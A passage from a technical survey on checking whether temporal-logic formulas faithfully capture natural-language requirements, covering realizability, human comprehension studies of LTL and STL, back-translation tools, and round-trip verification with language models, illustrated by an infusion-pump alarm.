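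In the flight control system, the formulas matched the English requirements, but the requirements themselves could conflict. A component had to set a signal gain to 1 if a data link failed, and to 0 if the link reported that the component had failed. A failed link could send that report, which would require the gain to be both 1 and 0. Both the engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalized them had overlooked this possibility.

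Gacek and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a failed link never sends such a report. This makes the requirements realizable, but it is a bold assumption about a broken device. If it is false, the conflict remains and the check no longer detects it.

Tools can propose assumptions too. In *ARSENAL*, Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues (2014) automatically translated English requirements for an infant incubator into logic and found the result unrealizable. If the temperature regulator's status became good just as its start-up timer ran out, the requirements called for the regulator to enter both normal operation and failure. The tool proposed assuming that the two events never coincide. An engineer would have to check whether the hardware guarantees this. If it doesn't, the requirements need to specify which event takes priority.

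Every added assumption makes the check easier to pass, because it removes some of the environment's moves. If the assumptions contradict each other, no environment can meet them and every specification passes. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) guards against this by requiring that the environment be able to realize the added assumptions.

Sometimes the environment can meet the assumptions, but the system can prevent it from doing so. Suppose we assume that a nurse acknowledges the alarm again and again, and that a nurse can acknowledge it only just after it has sounded. A controller that never sounds the alarm makes it impossible for both assumptions to hold. Under GR(1), the controller then doesn't have to satisfy F3, which applies only if the assumptions are met. The requirements are therefore realizable, and never sounding the alarm is a winning strategy.

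Maoz and Ringert call a specification non-well-separated if the system can satisfy it by making the assumptions about its environment fail, and they report that the problem is common. A solver can test for it by replacing the system's goals with an impossible one. If the system can still satisfy the specification, it must be making the assumptions fail.

### What a pass leaves open

Each of the five alarm formulas is realizable on its own, since a controller can satisfy any of them by leaving the alarm on all the time. Passing a realizability check shows that a system could satisfy the formulas, but that system may be nothing like the one the expert had in mind.

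Maoz and Ringert used their tool to generate a controller for a Lego forklift. The controller satisfied every requirement in the specification, but it sent a lift command when the fork had already lifted cargo, and this destroyed the lifting mechanism. They then added a requirement that forbids lifting when the forklift is loaded.

Conner and colleagues generated controllers that decide what a robot does next after an action succeeds or fails. With one way of formalizing retries, some realizable specifications produced controllers that entered loops from which the robot could never reach its goal. The researchers now search each generated controller for such loops before a robot runs it.

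The wrong formula can even be realizable when the right one is not. Suppose the pump's designers keep M and add the reasonable assumption that every period of maintenance eventually ends. F3 and M are then realizable, because the controller can wait until maintenance ends to sound the alarm. F2 and M are still unrealizable, because maintenance can outlast F2's deadline. An engineer who checks only realizability would replace F2, the formula the expert wants, with F3, which lets the alarm sound a week late.

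## Can people check a formula by reading it?

A solver cannot detect that F3 = G(p → F a) is the wrong alarm formula, because only the expert knows that the alarm has a deadline. One remedy is to show someone the formula and ask whether it is right, and many researchers assume that this works. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to humans, and none had tested this on anyone but their own authors.

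### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, most of them volunteers from the general public. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. The participants learned a version of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each question showed a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical signals to the operators of LTL. The specification restricted the plans that blue could follow, and participants chose one of three answers:

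- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Each participant judged a random 30 of 60 cases, after practice questions with feedback, and earned $0.67 for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

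A specification that lets blue lose is too weak. Participants in the experiment did not have to notice specifications that are too strong, because one that forbids most of the winning plans still counts as valid. By the same rule, a participant who saw the alarm formulas would have had to accept both F1 and F2.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees, and some as indented text with English words in place of the symbols. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore probably not the main difficulty. However, the text kept the structure of the formula, so it differed from the sentence an engineer would write. The size of the specification had no significant effect either, but the longest had only 49 symbols.

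### A bias towards approval

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about specifications that let blue lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of checking whether every permitted plan wins. A reader can easily make the same mistake with F3 by picturing a pump whose alarm comes promptly and noticing that the formula allows it.

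People show the same bias with formulas that are too strong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge conditions that language models had written for the results of short functions. A condition was incorrect if it rejected at least one correct result. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

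One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. An incorrect condition for it kept the repeats from the first list, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it required the answer 1, 1 instead of 1. Only 10% of the programmers who judged this condition noticed the error. The programmers also rated how fully each condition covered the function's behaviour, in effect judging whether it was too weak. Those ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs that a condition could catch.

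Experience seems to help only a little. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 familiar participants were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the reviewer is right. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience with Python or with writing such conditions predicted accuracy.

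At these rates, a reviewer's approval is only weak evidence that a formula is right. As a rough calculation, suppose 30 out of 100 formulas are wrong and reviewers do as well as the Python programmers. They would approve about 52 of the 70 right formulas and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. About 23% of the approved formulas would still be wrong, compared with 30% before the review, and the reviewers would have rejected 18 right ones. The true figures will vary with the reviewers and the formulas, but a checking method that does no better than this is hardly worth an expert's time.

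The programmers also took longer when they spotted an incorrect condition (123 seconds on average) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while they judged conditions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that a condition was wrong, they worked through a specific example that broke it. They usually did this to confirm a suspicion they already had, which a condition that looks right wouldn't raise.

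### Making readers work through examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the first STL experiment, tested whether people do better when they have to show their work. In a similar game, 55 adults each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would average 50% correct.

One group only read the specifications. A second group had to draw routes before answering. They drew three winning routes that satisfied the specification to support the answer "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it to support "invalid". A third group did the same, but software rejected any route that broke the specification. Hurley and colleagues call this active learning, after the teaching method.

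| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly, even though the people who drew routes spent about twice as long. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

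The 65% is not clear evidence of progress over the earlier 45%, because the participants chose between two answers instead of three and the average leaves out eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the strength of the approval bias may depend on the task.

The routes people drew partly explain why drawing them helped so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes did not satisfy the specification, although the instructions asked for ones that did. But when the specification was invalid, people who got it wrong were *more* likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found three winning routes and concluded that the specification was valid. Three winning routes don't rule out a losing one, just as examples of prompt alarms don't reveal that F3 also permits a late one.

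One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught, and checked whether the formula ruled that out. This is a much better approach, because a single bad run that the formula allows proves it is too weak.

### What readers get wrong about time

The STL experiments show how often people fail, but not what they misunderstand. The best evidence on that comes from the LTL surveys that Greenman and colleagues ran in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's, which exposed confusions that a teacher might not have thought of. In the later rounds, 57 students, then 29 researchers, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud answered the most revealing questions.

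The surveys separately tested people's ability to decide whether a given run satisfies a formula, describe a formula in English, and write a formula for an English sentence. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) gave similar questions to new groups. One group, 24 people reached through a research symposium on a version of LTL for runs that end, also answered questions about that version.

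| Group | Wrong about a run | Wrong describing a formula | Wrong writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | no rate given | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | no rate given | 15% | 28% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students before their first LTL lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the groups answered different questions. But writing was harder than reading in every group, so people who can't be trusted to write a formula may still be able to help check one by reading it. Judging whether a run satisfies a formula looks easiest, partly because a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess than a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the first survey's answers about runs and found signs of the approval bias there too, since people had more trouble when the run did not satisfy the formula.

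Both surveys sorted the wrong answers into a catalogue of misconceptions. The table applies five of these misconceptions to the pump, where n means "a nurse acknowledges the alarm".

| Misconception | Formula | What the reader believes | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | p → F a | An alarm follows every trigger | An alarm sounds if the trigger holds in the very first step |
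| "Until" ends its first part | a U n | The alarm is off once the nurse acknowledges it | The alarm is on up to that point, and may stay on |
| "Until" can wait forever | a U n | If no nurse comes, the alarm just keeps ringing | A nurse must come at some point |
| "Next" covers the steps in between | X X a | The alarm is on now and for the next two steps | The alarm is on two steps from now |
| The past takes care of itself | F(a ∧ X G ¬a) | The alarm is on in exactly one step | The alarm is on at least once and then, at some point, stops for good |

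Many people wrongly believed that an "until" formula can hold even if the awaited event never happens. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud showed this belief when they described formulas, and so did two of the researchers. A reader who believes this would miss that a U n is too strong for the pump, because the pump violates the formula if no nurse ever comes.

The first row describes the misconception that turns F3 into F5. A reviewer who shares it will read F5 as if it had a G in front, mistake it for F3, and approve it. One of the survey's formulas, Red → X X X Red, is like F5 an implication with no G in front. Four researchers and four of the 11 students who thought aloud described it as if the G were there.

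This habit doesn't affect a solver, and the vacuity check did flag F5 for a pump that starts idle. A tool can also apply each misconception in the catalogue to a formula, producing plausible wrong versions to compare it with.

### Experienced readers

Older research on Z, a notation that describes software with sets and logic, also found shared misconceptions. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot report that every participant in a pilot study made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. They warn that peer review may miss such errors, since the reviewer is likely to make them too.

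Their main experiments tested how 120 people who knew Z drew conclusions from it. On "if … then" statements, participants were right 79% of the time when the material was about colours and shapes, and 90% when it was about realistic systems such as a nuclear reactor. On some questions, up to 45% committed a well-known fallacy by concluding p from "if p then a" and a. A reader who makes this mistake about the alarm will think every alarm proves an overrun, and will not notice that all five formulas allow the alarm to ring for no reason.

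Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students towards the end of a course on Z. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 83% about a simple implication and 66% about an implication inside another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose definition did not cover every situation. This is discouraging because finding cases a formula fails to cover is a large part of checking a requirement.

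Careful reading can still find many errors. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer who had experience with the proof language Lean and had helped create the dataset checked 300 formal program specifications, using a set of questions for each part. Together, the review and separate attempts to prove programs correct exposed 14 specification errors. The review caught 12, including 9 that the proof attempts had not exposed. In those nine cases, a proof had already shown that a runnable version of the specification agreed with the formal one, but both contained the same mistake. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed, and few requirements are reviewed this carefully.

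### Reading one's own requirement

These experiments did not test whether domain experts can judge formulas for their own requirements. In the STL experiments, the intent came from the rules of a game that participants had just learned. An expert on infusion pumps would know the intent of their own requirement far better, and might think of a late alarm at once. Hurley and colleagues agree that people who know the task would make more useful participants.

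The capture-the-flag task was also harder than reading alone, because participants had to work out what every permitted plan would do on a particular map. Some of their errors may therefore have been planning errors. The researchers' 15% error rate in describing LTL formulas is probably closer to how often trained people misread one. But the survey formulas were only a few symbols long, and someone who describes a formula correctly may still misjudge whether it matches what was intended.

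Knowing the domain could also make people less accurate at checking formulas. Vinter and colleagues saw signs that people who read realistic material let their beliefs about the world influence their conclusions. An expert who has only worked with prompt alarms may read promptness into F3. Expectations about the formulas could matter too. Half of the capture-the-flag specifications were wrong, but a reviewer whose last fifty formulas were all correct may check the next one less carefully.

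The expert often can't read the formula. Ye and Yin (2026) note in *Feedback Makes Perfect* that the engineers and users who hold the requirements are rarely fluent in STL. A logic specialist then has to check the formula instead. The specialist can see that F3 sets no limit on how late the alarm may come, but doesn't know whether the patient can wait.

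## Does putting the formula back into plain language help an expert see the mistake?

Back-translation turns a formula into plain language so that an expert who can't read formulas can compare it with what they had in mind. In a simple case from Ye and Yin, a user asks that a projector room's blackout blind remain closed for the next 5 minutes. A language model writes F[0,300] blind_closed, where the brackets give a time limit in seconds. The back-translation reads "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". Without having to look at the formula, the user objects that one instant is not enough, and the model replaces F with G.

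Translating a formula back into plain language helps only if the sentence means the same as the formula and the expert notices what is wrong with it. Meeting both conditions is hard because making a sentence more exact often makes it harder to read.

### Text from fixed rules

The simplest translator has one template per operator, replacing G with "in every step from now on", F with "in this step or some later one", and the arrow with "if … then". If every template is right and the text makes clear which parts belong together, the text is guaranteed to mean the same as the formula. But the names of the symbols come from a glossary that somebody wrote, and any error in it carries over into the text. For example, the glossary might wrongly describe the pump's rotation counter as "volume the patient has received", and the text would then use that description.

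Guta and Kusper (2025), in *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, built a rule-based translator that turns UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, into plain language. They ruled out language models for this step because they wanted every sentence to be explainable. They tested the translator on a web shop. One requirement was to recalculate the totals including tax and shipping, and another was to check the stock whenever the cart changes. For both, the translator returned the same list of the shopping cart's data fields, operations and relationships, word for word. The shop's owner could hardly use this list to check either requirement. Guta and Kusper conclude that mechanical translation is not enough, however well the text is worded, and that the text has to match the original's level of abstraction.

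Controlled English avoids this problem because the engineer writes the sentence first. In FRET, a fixed algorithm derives the formula from the engineer's restricted English, so every formula comes with a sentence of the same meaning. Property patterns, a catalogue of common types of requirement with a fixed formula for each, work in a similar way. In FRET's English, F1, F2 and F3 all require the pump to satisfy the alarm condition whenever there is an overrun, and differ only in whether it must do so "immediately", "within 1 tick" or "eventually". An expert with no training in logic can see that difference.

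The reader still has to know how the controlled English defines its words. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Requirements Formalization* that in FRET "upon" means the moment a condition first becomes true, and "whenever" means every step in which it is true. Suppose an overrun lasts ten steps and the alarm has to sound within one step. With "upon", one beep at the start is enough, but with "whenever", the alarm has to sound at least every second step. Few readers would guess this difference from everyday English. Controlled English also can't express every formula, although Mendoza and colleagues cite earlier work in which a finite set of patterns covered more than 90% of requirements.

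### Text from a trained translator

In *Towards Explainable Formal Methods*, Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini (2022) trained a neural network to translate LTL into English, hoping for more flexible and readable text than rule-based translation produces. One of them wrote translations for 54 formulas and another checked them. They then swapped the letters in these formulas to produce 12,192 training and test pairs.

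On the test pairs, the network averaged a BLEU score of 93.53%. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference text, so it is a poor guide to whether the meaning is right. The network translated (c ∧ q) U o as requiring u to hold at some point, although the formula contains no signal called u. That translation scored 94%, slightly above the average. For (c U q) ∧ (o U q), the network left out the second half. The training data also had no temporal operators inside one another, so the network was not trained to translate even F3, which has an F inside a G.

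Modern language models write much better English and can handle nested operators, but they don't guarantee that the English matches the formula either. Ye and Yin require their translator to take every threshold and time limit from the formula instead of inferring it. Their back-translations agreed with expert judgments in 99.5% of cases, versus at most 94.4% when the requirement and the formula were compared directly. They caution that a user's acceptance is only as reliable as the back-translation.

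A back-translation can also be accurate and still leave out the detail that matters. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example about inserting an element into a list in Java. One candidate formula crashes if the inserted element is "null", Java's marker for a missing object. Its back-translation says only that the element at the position "equals the inserted element". A language model compared this text with the requirement and gave it a perfect score.

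### Exact text and readable text

The table shows literal and fluent translations of three alarm formulas, with "overrun" standing for the trigger p.

| Formula | Literal text | Fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| F2 = G(p → (a ∨ X a)) | In every step, if there is an overrun, the alarm is on in that step or the next one | The alarm follows an overrun |
| F3 = G(p → F a) | In every step, if there is an overrun, the alarm is on in that step or some later one | The alarm follows an overrun |
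| F4 = F p → F a | If there is an overrun in the first step or some later one, the alarm is on in the first step or some later one | If there is an overrun, the alarm sounds |

F3 and the intended formula, F2, have the same fluent text, so an expert can't tell from it that F3 is missing the deadline. The fluent text for F4 doesn't help either, because most readers will assume that the alarm comes after the overrun.

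The literal text contains all these differences, but they are easy to miss. The wording of F2 and F3 differs only in "the next one" and "some later one". To see what is wrong with F4, the reader has to notice that both halves count from the first step, so the alarm may come before the overrun. These formulas are also very short, and a literal translation of a long one could fill pages. In the capture-the-flag experiment, replacing symbols with English words while keeping the formula's structure made no significant difference to accuracy.

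Stating what the formula leaves open may help more. "After every overrun the alarm comes, however long the wait" is easy to read and hard to misunderstand, although no symbol in F3 corresponds to "however long the wait". Cherukuri and colleagues did something similar in their reference translation of G(a → b), adding in brackets that a does not need to hold for the formula to be true. A template could attach such a remark to every arrow, and another to every F without a deadline, while keeping the text exact. But templates for single operators would miss the warning needed for F4, "possibly before the overrun", because it depends on how the formula's operators combine.

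### Hiding the requirement from the translator

A language model that has read the original requirement may correct the formula's mistake when it translates the formula into plain language. Given F3 and the requirement, it might write that the alarm activates when a bolus is active and the volume exceeds 400 mL. The expert would recognize their own requirement and approve F3.

Explanations from the model that wrote the formula carry the same risk. For example, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes prompting models to explain each formula they write by linking parts of the requirement to parts of the formula. This may help a reader follow the formula, but the model has access to the requirement while it writes the explanation.

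*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two language models. The first translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement. The second then compares that translation with the requirement without seeing the formal statement.

In one of their examples, a program has to remove the front element of a list. Its contract, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requires the result to contain every element from position 0 to just before the last position. The verifier accepted this contract. The first model described the result as having all elements except the last one, and the second pointed out that the program removes the wrong end. The first model's description revealed the fault even though its input included the program's name, remove_front, which hints at the intention. A translator might do worse with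 F3 if the symbols are called "overrun" and "alarm", since people expect alarms to be prompt. Using neutral letters during translation would remove that hint.

Socket's package page for *claimcheck* reports a small test with 36 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a Dafny lemma (a statement for Dafny to prove). Eight of the lemmas were deliberately wrong.

| Who saw what | Correct verdicts |
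|---|---|
| Separate models, with the translator not shown the requirement | 96.3% |
| One model, told to translate before comparing | 86.1% |
| A coding agent that saw everything at once | 69.4% |

The coding agent did worse than approving all 36 lemmas without checking them, which would have scored 78%. But the agent also had different general instructions and a less structured way of answering, so the separation may not explain the whole gap.

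Amster and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Dafny and three proof languages (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). They scored each method by averaging the share of correct statements it approved and the share of wrong ones it rejected. A single model that compared each requirement directly with its formal statement scored 80–84%, depending on the language. When given a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors, the model scored 83–89%. claimcheck, whose models also had such lists, scored 88–93%.

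Hiding the requirement from the translator raised claimcheck's score only slightly in this test, by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

Most of claimcheck's advantage came from approving more of the right statements. Compared with the single model that had the list, it caught more of the wrong statements only in Dafny (94.5% versus 92.3%), and it caught fewer in Lean (88.4% versus 95.9%). These results are better evidence that blind back-translation prevents false alarms than that it exposes more mistakes. Many of the wrong statements were also crude. In Isabelle, 285 of the 310 were negations of the right statement, which are far easier to spot than the step from F2 to F3.

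Liu and colleagues found that back-translation helped only slightly. When they compared the back-translation with the requirement clause by clause, a correct formula outscored an incorrect one about 66% of the time, versus 62% when they compared the formula itself with the requirement and 50% for guessing. A simpler comparison of the back-translation with the requirement reached 61%, no better than using the formula itself.

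In these tests, a model compares the back-translation with the written requirement, not with what the expert meant. The alarm sentence has no deadline, so a model could reasonably label F3 a match. The same limit applies when a machine turns the back-translation into logic again and a solver compares the two formulas, as Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett do in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*.

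### Correcting a formula piece by piece

Another approach is to have the expert check small pieces instead of the whole formula. The tool *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to match fragments of the requirement with parts of the formula. For "grant 0 and grant 1 do not hold at the same time", it shows the phrase "do not hold at the same time" next to ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The user can edit, add or delete these pairs, and the model then writes a new formula.

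One of their test sentences is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which has the same form as F2. The tool produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. After someone changed the formula paired with "b must hold in the next two steps" to b ∨ X b, the tool produced the intended formula.

Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. With Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, the tool translated 16 correctly on the first attempt (44%). Edits to the pairs fixed 15 of the other 20, bringing the total to 31 (86%). But the researchers made these edits knowing what each expert had meant, so the result shows that users can repair a formula by editing the pairs, but not whether they would notice it was wrong.

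A formula can be wrong even if every piece looks right. In their instructions to the model, Cosler and colleagues translate the sentence "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g." They pair "every" with G, "followed by" with the arrow and "eventually" with F, which gives G r → F g. By the usual convention, G applies only to r, so the formula requires a grant only if there is a request in every step. The intended formula is G(r → F g), which has the same form as F3.

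Pairs can also hide a missing operator. The alarm sentence has no word for "always", so if the tool produced F5 = p → F a, the user would see a sensible match for each phrase, and no pair would show that the G is missing.

*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SynthTL, a tool that addresses the assembly problem by arranging the pieces in a tree. Each node pairs a phrase with a short formula. Placeholders in the formula stand for the nodes below, and a program fills them in by fixed rules. If every node is right, the whole formula is right, so nobody has to read it.

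The researchers tried SynthTL on three specifications for the AMBA AHB bus, which connects the parts of a chip. The final formulas had 351 to 490 symbols. The reviewer had to inspect 81 to 117 pieces per specification, which averaged 2–3% of the full formula's length. SynthTL produced the correct formula in all six experiments. nl2spec failed in all six, even though the researchers gave it correct pieces to assemble.

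Together, the pieces were 1.2 to 2.5 times as long as the full formula, so the reviewer had more to read. The experiments also assumed that the reviewer never makes a mistake. In one experiment, none of the model's suggestions was right for 18 of the pieces, so the reviewer had to supply the correct formula. If a real reviewer had a 95% chance of noticing each of these faults, independently of the others, the chance of noticing all 18 would be about 40%.

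ARTEMIS, the tool that Mendoza and colleagues presented in 2026, also divides the requirement into pieces, but users don't read any formulas. They first confirm that the pieces together contain everything in the original sentence. Then, for each piece, they accept or reject short runs with only a few signals. In one example, an autopilot has to "latch an autopilot pullup", and the model generates nine possible meanings. The runs show only whether the pull-up command is on or off at each step, and three answers are enough to choose one meaning.

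Across 218 real requirements, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 runs per requirement, while an earlier tool that shows runs of the whole formula needed up to 93. The users were simulated and judged every run by an expert's formula, so they were never wrong. The researchers also made sure that an acceptable formula was always among the candidates. The language model alone failed to produce one within 1,000 attempts for 14% of the requirements. In those cases, a real user could judge every run correctly and still end up with a wrong formula.

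### Do people catch the wrong formulas?

Few experiments have tested how often readers of a back-translation notice that the formula is wrong. Cherukuri and colleagues measured similarity to a reference text and planned an experiment in which students would pick the runs that satisfy a formula, with or without an explanation. That experiment would test whether students understand the formula, not whether they notice that it differs from a requirement. Guta and Kusper did not measure error detection. In the tests of nl2spec, SynthTL and ARTEMIS, whoever made the corrections already knew the right answer, and claimcheck uses a language model as the judge.

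Ye and Yin come closest to answering this question. They tested strong language models on 500 requirements written by experts. The models produced the right formula about 89% of the time on the first attempt and 98.0–99.2% of the time after feedback on back-translations, so at least four in five of the initially wrong formulas must have ended up right. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the feedback with a bare instruction to try again, which shows that the content of the feedback mattered.

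These figures depend on how well the model repairs a mistake as well as on someone noticing it, so they do not give a detection rate for human readers. The weakest model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, which could happen even if the reader spotted every error. Ye and Yin also ran a user study with 280 sessions, which they say confirms the process is reliable, but the accuracy figures come from a much larger set of trials with seven models.

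The blackout blind is also an easy case, because the back-translation plainly contradicts the request. The literal text of F3 does not contradict the alarm sentence, so to reject it, the expert has to notice that both lack a deadline.

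## Can a machine confirm a formula by translating it there and back?

Someone who checks a back-translation has to compare two pieces of ordinary text, and there is no exact test of whether two texts mean the same thing. For formulas there often is one. A round trip therefore turns the back-translation into logic again and leaves the comparison to a solver:

1. **Formalization.** A language model turns the requirement into a formula φ.
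2. **Back-translation.** A model turns φ into plain text without seeing the requirement.
3. **Re-formalization.** A model turns that text into a second formula ψ, without seeing the requirement or φ.
4. **Comparison.** A solver looks for a case that φ allows and ψ forbids (φ ∧ ¬ψ), and then for the reverse (ψ ∧ ¬φ). If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns a case on which they differ.

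The table shows four possible round trips for the alarm requirement. The expert wants F2, which allows one step of delay. F3 is wrong because it has no deadline.

| φ | Back-translation | ψ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | After every overrun, the alarm is on in that step or the next | F2 | Equivalent |
| F3 | After every overrun, the alarm is on in that step or some later one | F3 | Equivalent |
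| F2 | The alarm follows every overrun | F3 | Different |
| F3 | The alarm follows every overrun | F3 | Equivalent |

F3 passes both times, but F2 passes only if the back-translation keeps the deadline. If it drops the deadline, the solver returns a run such as {p}, { }, {a}, { }, which F3 allows and F2 forbids. The engineer then gets a warning about F2, even though it is the correct formula.

### What agreement measures

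The solver compares φ with ψ, which depends only on φ and the two later translations, so the comparison does not use the requirement. If back-translation and re-formalization were perfect, every formula would pass, even one written for a different requirement.

A pass therefore shows that the two later translations preserved the meaning of φ, but it is only indirect evidence that φ was correct. The hope is that a model that has difficulty expressing a requirement will produce a muddled formula, and that the later translations are less likely to preserve a muddled formula's meaning.

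A careless back-translation sometimes exposes an earlier error. F5 = p → F a lacks the G, so it covers only the first step. An accurate back-translation keeps that restriction, so F5 passes despite the error. A careless one might read "whenever there is an overrun", which translates to F3, and the difference between F3 and F5 reveals the missing G. Hall and Eiers had a language model formalize 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, and all 64 passed a round-trip check, but accurate translators would produce that result whether or not the formulas were right.

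Amrollahi and colleagues treat agreement between the two formulas as evidence of a faithful formalization, but call it "necessary but not sufficient" because both formulas may contain the same mistake. Agreement is necessary for the whole round trip to be correct, but not for φ itself to be correct, since an error in a later step can make a correct φ fail the check, as in the third row of the table.

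### A trial on Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues tried the procedure on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They had no correct formulas to check the results against. Each set of rules had a fixed vocabulary of symbols, such as one for a vehicle's speed at a given time. The solver can't compare the formulas without a shared vocabulary, but a symbol with the wrong meaning would appear in both formulas and go unnoticed.

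When the formulas differed, a model diagnosed the failure. It first compared the rule with φ, then φ with the back-translation, and stopped at the first mismatch. If it found none, it attributed the failure to the re-formalization. A model then used the diagnosis to redo the faulty step, and every later step was redone too. The system allowed three rounds of repair. For comparison, the researchers also tried repairing a random step and restarting the whole round trip.

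| Rules and model | Agreement without repair | Random step repaired | Whole trip redone | Diagnosed step repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 45% | 67% | 65% | 85% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62% | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67% | 78% | 86% | 79% |

Diagnosis helped Claude most on the traffic rules. On the wildlife rules, it did slightly better than redoing the whole round trip, but that lead disappeared when the researchers averaged two repeat runs. Across all the settings, every kind of repair failed on 26 rules. These rules typically contained exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on another quantity, or needed a symbol that the vocabulary lacked.

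The rise from 45% to 85% doesn't measure a rise in correct formulas, because only a repair to the formalization changes φ, the formula an engineer would use. On the traffic rules, Claude blamed the formalization in only 25% of its diagnoses, so most repairs left φ alone and changed the later steps until they matched it. That is reasonable if φ was right and the warning was false, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the repair removes a genuine warning. One of the researchers diagnosed 11 failed trips without seeing the system's answers and agreed with it on 7.

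To test whether agreement goes with faithfulness, the researchers used a separate, smaller model to compare each rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model labeled the two unrelated or contradictory for 9–24% of the rules that passed, depending on the setting, and for 14–45% of those that failed. Part of this link is automatic, because a bad back-translation differs from the rule and also tends to make the formulas disagree, even when φ is correct.

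A better test is to compare φ with the rule directly. One researcher did this for 25 rules without knowing the solver's verdicts, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 failing ones. The other four formulas each had one detail wrong. Passing formulas were faithful more often, but if the verdicts were unrelated to faithfulness, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. Most of the warnings in this sample were also false alarms.

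### Checking in several directions

A round trip always starts from the formula. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the requirement. Its tool takes a program, its contract and a description in ordinary language, and runs six tests. In one, the Dafny verifier proves that the program satisfies the contract. In the other five, GPT-4 reads one of the three items and writes a new version of another, which the tool compares with the original. The tool compares contracts by proof, programs by running them on five inputs, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they match.

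The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and made four faulty variants of each. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct examples (75%) and none of the 240 faulty ones. When each test could succeed on any of ten attempts, Clover accepted 52 correct examples (87%) and no faulty ones.

The individual tests were much less reliable. The table shows single-attempt results for the three tests that involve rewriting to or from the contract, on the 60 correct examples and on 60 variants whose contract was too weak.

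| What GPT-4 read | What it wrote | Weak contracts rejected | Correct examples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Contract | 100% | 15% |
| Contract | Program | 43% | 12% |
| Contract | Description | 40% | 0% |

The bottom row is ordinary back-translation. GPT-4 often overlooked omissions when it compared two descriptions. Amster and colleagues used claimcheck on variants of the same programs and found that newer models do better.

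The test in the top row includes the requirement in the comparison again, because GPT-4 formalizes the description from scratch and Dafny compares the result with the existing contract. The test's false alarms came mainly from GPT-4's errors in Dafny syntax.

This test works well partly because Clover accepts only descriptions that determine a unique output for every input. The alarm sentence wouldn't qualify because it doesn't determine the deadline. Formalizing it again could easily produce F3 again.

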